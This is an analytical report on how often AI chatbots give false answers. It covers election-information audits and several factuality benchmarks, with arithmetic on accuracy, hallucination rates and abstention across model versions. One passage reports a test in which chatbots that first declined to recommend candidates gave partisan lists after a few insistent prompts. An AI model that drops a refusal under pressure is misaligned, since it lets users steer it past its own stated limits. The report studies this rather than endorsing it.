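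The error rate depended mainly on the product. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, Claude had given the fewest false replies, at 10%, compared with 40% for ChatGPT. The products had changed between the two tests, but the tests also require different abilities. NewsGuard's requires recognizing propaganda, while the voting questions require current local facts, such as this year's registration deadline in Michigan, one of the dates Claude got wrong. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that election rules differ between states and even between counties, and that details change with every election, so a chatbot that relies on an old or out-of-state page can easily give a wrong answer.

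Anthropic disputed the result for Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, the company said the researchers had collected some answers through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had found answers from the developer interface and the website to be similar. Anthropic's objection is plausible because a developer interface can lack the public product's default instructions. The nonprofit's comparison weakens that objection, but it was done internally, so outsiders cannot judge whether it covered enough voting questions to rule out a difference.

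Another audit, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), found a similar overall rate. Of the replies to general English questions, 6% were outdated and another 6% were inaccurate. Two replies from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day. Including the further 16% that were incomplete or unclear raises the total to 29%.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a much higher figure from a test by the company Forum AI, which found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. Forum AI used different questions and chatbots, and longer answers are more likely to contain at least one mistake. The difference in figures therefore does not show that chatbots got better or worse between Forum AI's test, reported in May, and the audits in the fall.

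Chatbots in the voting test still declined to answer some questions. For the four questions that the researchers asked in both English and Spanish, 14% of the English replies and 32% of the Spanish ones were refusals, errors or missing answers. The published summary does not give separate rates of false answers for the two languages, so it is unclear whether fewer of the Spanish replies were false.

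Some refusals also disappear when a user persists. In a separate test by NPR, five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates in New York races. Within two or three prompts, some of which said the user was in a hurry, all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to users who had described liberal or conservative views. A recommendation is not a false answer, but the test shows that audits that record only the first reply can count a chatbot as declining when it would answer if the user persisted.

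## Whether false answers follow capability

Audits are a poor way to compare successive models, because both the claims and the chatbots change between rounds. Giving many models the same questions without web search allows a cleaner comparison. In such tests, newer and larger models are usually more accurate, but the number of false answers follows no consistent trend. Some new models gave more false answers than their predecessors, and others gave about half as many.

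### Results from 2024 and 2025

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published the best-known early evidence of a link between capability and false answers in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). They tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reorganizing information, and graded each reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers and avoided far fewer questions. But many of their additional answers were wrong, and human checkers often accepted these because they sounded plausible.

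The "avoidant" category included both abstentions and off-topic replies, which early models often produced because nobody had trained them to answer questions. Avoidance therefore fell partly because models learned to give an answer at all, and only partly because they became less cautious. All of these models are now out of date.

OpenAI reported a similar pattern in April 2025, in the system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. The results below come from PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about public figures. The last column gives the remaining share of questions, assuming both published rates are shares of all questions.

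| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The newer o3 was more accurate than o1 but gave twice as many false answers. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, and therefore more correct ones and more false ones. The figures are consistent with this explanation, since the share of questions with neither a correct nor a false answer fell by 29 points, while correct answers rose by 12 and false ones by 17.

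Answering more questions may only partly explain the increase in false answers. About 25% of o1's answers were false, compared with 36% of o3's. If o3 had answered the additional 29% of questions at o1's error rate, false answers would have risen by only about 7 points. The questions o1 left unanswered were probably harder than average, which could account for the rest of the increase, but OpenAI wrote that finding the cause would take more research. It attributed o4-mini's poor result to its size, since smaller models have less world knowledge.

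### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience allows a broader comparison, because Artificial Analysis uses it to test new models from many companies. An AI agent wrote the original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. They cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer from memory, without tools. Jackson and colleagues argue that stored knowledge matters even when a model can search, because the model needs that knowledge to choose search terms. For example, a model asked about "MCP" in a software question should search for "Model Context Protocol", not another phrase with the same initials.

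The benchmark's main result is the net score, which applies a 1-point penalty for false answers. Artificial Analysis reports it per 100 questions, together with accuracy and the hallucination rate (false answers as a share of the questions not answered correctly). The number of false answers follows from any two of the three:

false answers per 100 = (100 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

false answers per 100 = accuracy − net score

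When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in Jackson and colleagues' results, at 4.8, and a hallucination rate of 48%. These figures imply that it answered about 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% falsely. Only three models scored above zero, so nearly all the models tested gave more false answers than correct ones.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, along with 600 that it had published. It also added new questions and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new set because the questions changed, so scores from before October are not directly comparable with later ones.

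Changing the grader can also change the figures. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched the grading of AA-Omniscience from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna. It found that most models moved by less than a point on its overall Intelligence Index, but the Index combines many benchmarks, so a larger change in one of them could be hidden. Claude Fable 5's net score was 40 at its launch in June and 43 in a later ranking by Artificial Analysis, on the same version of AA-Omniscience. The new grader most likely explains the increase. Differences of two or three points therefore mean little unless the same grader assessed both models.

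### From one model to the next

The clearest recent case of accuracy and false answers rising together is Anthropic's change from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. Multiplying the hallucination rate by the number of questions per 100 not answered correctly gives about 22.0 false answers for Fable 5 (34.6 × 0.636) and about 23.8 for Fable 5.1 (32.8 × 0.726).

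Correct and false answers each rose by about 1.8 per 100 questions, so the net score stayed level. Artificial Analysis attributes the higher hallucination rate to Fable 5.1 attempting more questions. If a false answer does more harm than a correct one does good, the older model was slightly better on these questions.

With 6,000 questions, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.8 points between two such rates, so the rise is probably real but small. A change in the backup model could explain part of it. Anthropic's default setup passes questions that trigger its safety filters to another model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions for Fable 5, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered them. With Fable 5.1, such questions could also go to the newer Opus 5, which answers more readily, but replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 on 9% of the questions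 would probably add less than half a false answer per 100 questions.

Opus 5 also seems to have given more false answers than its predecessor. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 gained 7 points on AA-Omniscience over Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. The formula gives more false answers for Opus 5 whether the 7 points refer to accuracy or to the net score, as long as Opus 4.8's accuracy was below 75%, which it must have been because no model had yet reached 70%. For any plausible accuracy, the increase is about 2 to 4 false answers per 100 questions.

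A similar change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025 was less favorable. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* gives net scores of +2 for GPT-5.1 and −4 for GPT-5.2, both at the "high" reasoning setting. This 6-point fall means that false answers per 100 questions increased by 6 more than correct answers did. If GPT-5.2 was more accurate at all, it gave over 6 more false answers per 100 questions than GPT-5.1.

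Google's next model, by contrast, gave fewer false answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 50%, down from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, and an accuracy of 53%, about the same as before. At that accuracy, false answers fell from about 41 to 24 per 100 questions, while questions it declined to answer or got partly correct rose from about 6 to 24.

This is strong evidence that false answers can change independently of knowledge, because the model answered about as many questions correctly as before. The simpler remedies reduced correct answers too. When Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro each SimpleQA question twice, it gave 19 fewer false answers per 100 questions but also 10 fewer correct ones. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 17 fewer false answers per 100 questions with almost no loss of accuracy. The two tests use different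 questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Google improved the model's choice of which questions to decline.

In September 2026, OpenAI raised accuracy and reduced false answers at the same time. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was 4 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol and had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with Sol's 92%. This rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so if Sol's accuracy was 50%, false answers fell from 46 to about 23 per 100 questions. They fell by nearly half or more whatever Sol's accuracy was.

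These cases follow a simple rule. When accuracy rises, false answers rise too only if the hallucination rate grows by a larger factor than

(100 − old accuracy) / (100 − new accuracy)

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the share of questions not answered correctly shrank by a factor of 34.6/32.8, or about 1.05, while the hallucination rate grew by a factor of 1.14, so false answers increased. If a model already knows a lot, the same gain in accuracy means its hallucination rate must grow by a larger factor for false answers to increase. That factor is 1.11 when accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, and 1.33 when it rises from 80% to 85%. A model whose hallucination rate is already above 90% can hardly guess more often, so any sizable gain in accuracy must reduce its false answers.

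### A year of leading models

The next table lists leading models tested on the original questions, in order of release. The false-answer figures and some of the others come from the formulas above.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | False answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 53% | 88% | 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 50% | 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37 |
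| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 64% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 62% | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24 |

(The hallucination rate for Opus 5 comes from a ranking published after its launch and is higher than the 50% that The Decoder reported. The change of grader may explain the difference.)

Over a year, from Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.1, the accuracy of Anthropic's leading models nearly doubled and false answers fell by about 7 per 100 questions, even though the hallucination rate rose from 48% to 73%. The later model guessed more often when it did not know the answer, but there were far fewer such questions. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, however, the growth in knowledge did not outweigh the growth in guessing.

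GPT-5.5 shows why accuracy is a poor guide to false answers. When Artificial Analysis tested it, it had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%, but came third on the net score. It was 4 percentage points more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro was at launch, but gave about 13 more false answers per 100 questions.

The table includes only models that led or nearly led one of Artificial Analysis' rankings, so a model with many false answers and middling accuracy would not appear. The table can show that accurate models differ widely in how often they give false answers, but a correlation between accuracy and false answers calculated from it would not apply to models in general.

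Models can also be equally capable overall and still differ in how much they guess. According to *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tied at 73 on the Intelligence Index, but GPT-5.2's net score on AA-Omniscience was −4 and Gemini 3 Pro's was +13. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on the Index in September 2026, though Astra's hallucination rate was 51% and Fable's was 73%. The first tie is better evidence because the Index did not yet include AA-Omniscience. By September it did, so Astra's lower hallucination rate had helped it tie with Fable.

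Another way to vary capability is to let the same model reason for longer. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 at three effort settings. As effort increases, accuracy rises from 77% to 78% to 79% and the net score from 64 to 65 to 67, so false answers fall from about 13 to 12 per 100. Claude Opus 5 gains a point of accuracy between its two highest settings, and its false answers fall from about 25 to 24 per 100. These differences are close to rounding error, but there is no sign in them that more reasoning makes these models guess more. Kirichenko and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not help an older model, s1.1, to abstain, but they tested this mainly on questions that had no good answer. Every question in AA-Omniscience has one.

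### The position in December 2026

On version 1.1 of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. It therefore gives about 12 false answers per 100 questions and declines or partly answers about 9. Fable 5.1 gave about 24 false answers per 100 on the old questions. The new questions are harder for most models, so the revision is unlikely to explain the improvement. Anthropic has probably raised accuracy and cut false answers at the same time.

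Fable 5.2 still has a hallucination rate of about 57%, because it gave false answers to 12 of the 21 questions it did not answer correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus has a lower rate but gave about 31 false answers, more than Fable 5.2 would have given even if it had answered all 21 falsely.

Gemini 4 Argon is at the other extreme, with a hallucination rate of 4%, the same as Gemini 4 Carbon's. At that rate, it gives at most 4 false answers per 100 questions, whatever its accuracy. Its net score is not among the three highest, the lowest of which is 64, so with so few false answers its accuracy can be at most about 66%. Fable 5.2 therefore gives at least 13 more correct answers per 100 questions.

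The choice between Fable 5.2 and Argon depends on how much harm a false answer would do. If Argon's accuracy is 48%, it would give about 2 false answers per 100 questions. With one point for each correct answer and a penalty of *p* points for each false one, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12*p* and Argon scores 48 − 2*p*, so Argon is better only if *p* is above about 3. If Argon's accuracy were as high as it could be, the threshold would be about 1.2. Argon would suit someone looking up a drug dose who can check elsewhere when it declines to answer, and Fable 5.2 would suit someone collecting leads they intend to verify anyway.

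Errors in the benchmark account for a larger share of recorded false answers as models improve. If 3% of the answer keys were wrong, a model that answered those questions correctly would have 3 correct answers per 100 questions marked as false. Those would make up a tenth of all false answers recorded for Claude 4.1 Opus and a quarter for Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis corrected faulty questions in the revision but does not report what share of questions, if any, are still faulty.

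Artificial Analysis also checked whether models do better on the new questions it has published than on those it keeps private, which could indicate that developers had trained on the public ones. Across 86 models, the average difference in net score was only 0.2 points. This mainly confirms that the two sets are equally difficult, because Artificial Analysis made the comparison when it launched version 1.1, before developers had much chance to train on the new public questions.

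### What the Intelligence Index rewards

*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, one of the most closely watched rankings of AI models, and removed the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. Kalai and colleagues had called for this kind of change. Google and OpenAI greatly reduced their models' hallucination rates after AA-Omniscience appeared, possibly in response to it. But the rates for Anthropic's models rose during the same period, and no developer has said how the benchmark affected its training.

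In the current Index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and the "non-hallucination rate" (100% minus the hallucination rate) for 5%. With these weights, a very accurate model can lower its total by learning more answers. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one it currently declines and changed in no other way. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, and it would still give 12 false answers per 100 questions. But its hallucination rate would rise from 57% (12/21) to 60% (12/20).

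| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Points from accuracy (10 × accuracy) | 7.90 | 8.00 |
| Points from non-hallucination (5 × rate) | 2.14 | 2.00 |
| Total | 10.04 | 10.00 |

The model would have learned something and made no new mistakes, but it would lose 0.04 points on the Index, while its net score would correctly rise from 67 to 68. This tiny loss comes from dividing by a number that shrinks as the model learns. At an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 50%, learning one more answer in every 100 questions would instead add about 0.05 points to the total, so a developer optimizing for the Index would have a slightly distorted incentive only near the top of the ranking.

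### Larger models

Accuracy on AA-Omniscience clearly rises with model size, at least among open-weight models, whose parameter counts are public. The usual explanation is that a model with more parameters can store more facts. In its June 2026 article on Fable 5, Artificial Analysis called the relationship strong enough to suggest that Fable 5 was larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. This is an inference, because Anthropic does not publish its models' sizes.

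The hallucination rate does not follow size in the same way. In the original results, Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than the larger and newer Kimi K2 models because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Tiny models have some of the lowest rates. MiniCPM5-1B, with about 1 billion parameters, had a rate of 1% in a 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, and LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8%.

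MiniCPM5-1B's rate of 1% means it gives at most one false answer per 100 questions, and it can achieve this by declining nearly all of them. Tiny models with such low rates are not, in any useful sense, better at separating questions they can answer correctly from those they can't. Other small models guess freely, so a developer's training choices seem to affect this rate more than the number of parameters does.

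The effect of size on the number of false answers depends on how much guessing changes along with it. The examples below are invented.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | False answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, cautious | 20% | 5% | 4 |
| Small, guesses half the time | 20% | 50% | 40 |
| Large, guesses half the time | 60% | 50% | 20 |
| Large, guesses nearly always | 60% | 90% | 36 |

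If two models are equally likely to guess, the larger one gives fewer false answers because it knows more. A large model that nearly always guesses can give fewer false answers than a small one that guesses half the time. But a small model that declines almost every question will give fewer false answers than either, so a company that replaces it with the large model will see false answers rise.

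On SimpleQA, Claude 3 Opus gave more false answers than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, while GPT-4o gave fewer than GPT-4o mini. These pairs differ in more than size, because companies often train small models differently. Nobody has published a test on models of current size in which only the number of parameters changed and post-training stayed the same.

### Where other benchmarks agree and disagree

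SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience both use short questions with one correct answer, and they rank recent models similarly. In the February 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's net score on SimpleQA was 43 and Claude Opus 4.5's was 7, a difference of 36 points. Gemini also led on AA-Omniscience, but by only 3 points, 13 to 10.

The difference in difficulty explains most of the drop in Gemini's score. It answered 71% of the SimpleQA questions correctly but only about 53% of those in AA-Omniscience. Because it hardly ever abstained, most of the lost correct answers became false ones, which rose from 28 to about 41 per 100. Each lost correct answer lowered its score by nearly two points, one for the correct answer and usually another for the false answer that replaced it. A model that abstains when it does not know the answer loses only one point. Harder questions therefore lower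 a guessing model's score more than an abstaining model's, and guessing can look almost harmless on a benchmark that is easy for the model.

The Arctic questions of Wilcox and colleagues provide a check on newer models. The models' order by abstention matches their hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience.

| Model | Hallucination rate, AA-Omniscience | Abstained on answerable Arctic questions |
|---|---|---|
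| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 0.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 73% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 63% |

This assumes that the "ChatGPT Astra" in the Arctic study was GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5 also declined more often than Fable 5.1 on both benchmarks, 12% against 7% on AA-Omniscience and 41% against 36% on the Arctic questions. So a model's tendency to guess partly carries over from one set of questions to another, although its abstention rate does not. The Arctic test listed "I abstain from answering" as an option, which probably made models abstain more often.

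Whether OpenAI's reduction in guessing also reduced correct answers depends on the benchmark. On AA-Omniscience, Astra gave fewer false answers than Sol and was 4 points more accurate. On the Arctic questions with a correct option, Sol answered about 58% correctly and 42% falsely, while Astra answered about 34% correctly and 3% falsely. The Arctic results suggest that, with less guessing, users got 24 fewer correct answers and 39 fewer false ones per 100 questions.

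The multiple-choice format probably accounts for part of the disagreement. A random choice among the four substantive options is right a quarter of the time, so Sol got some questions right by luck that Astra declined. A guess at an open question about an obscure fact is almost never right, so declining lowers accuracy very little. If Sol had guessed at random on the 63% of Arctic questions that Astra declined, it would have gained about 16 of the 24 points between them. Some of the remaining 8 or so points probably come from questions that Astra could have answered but declined.
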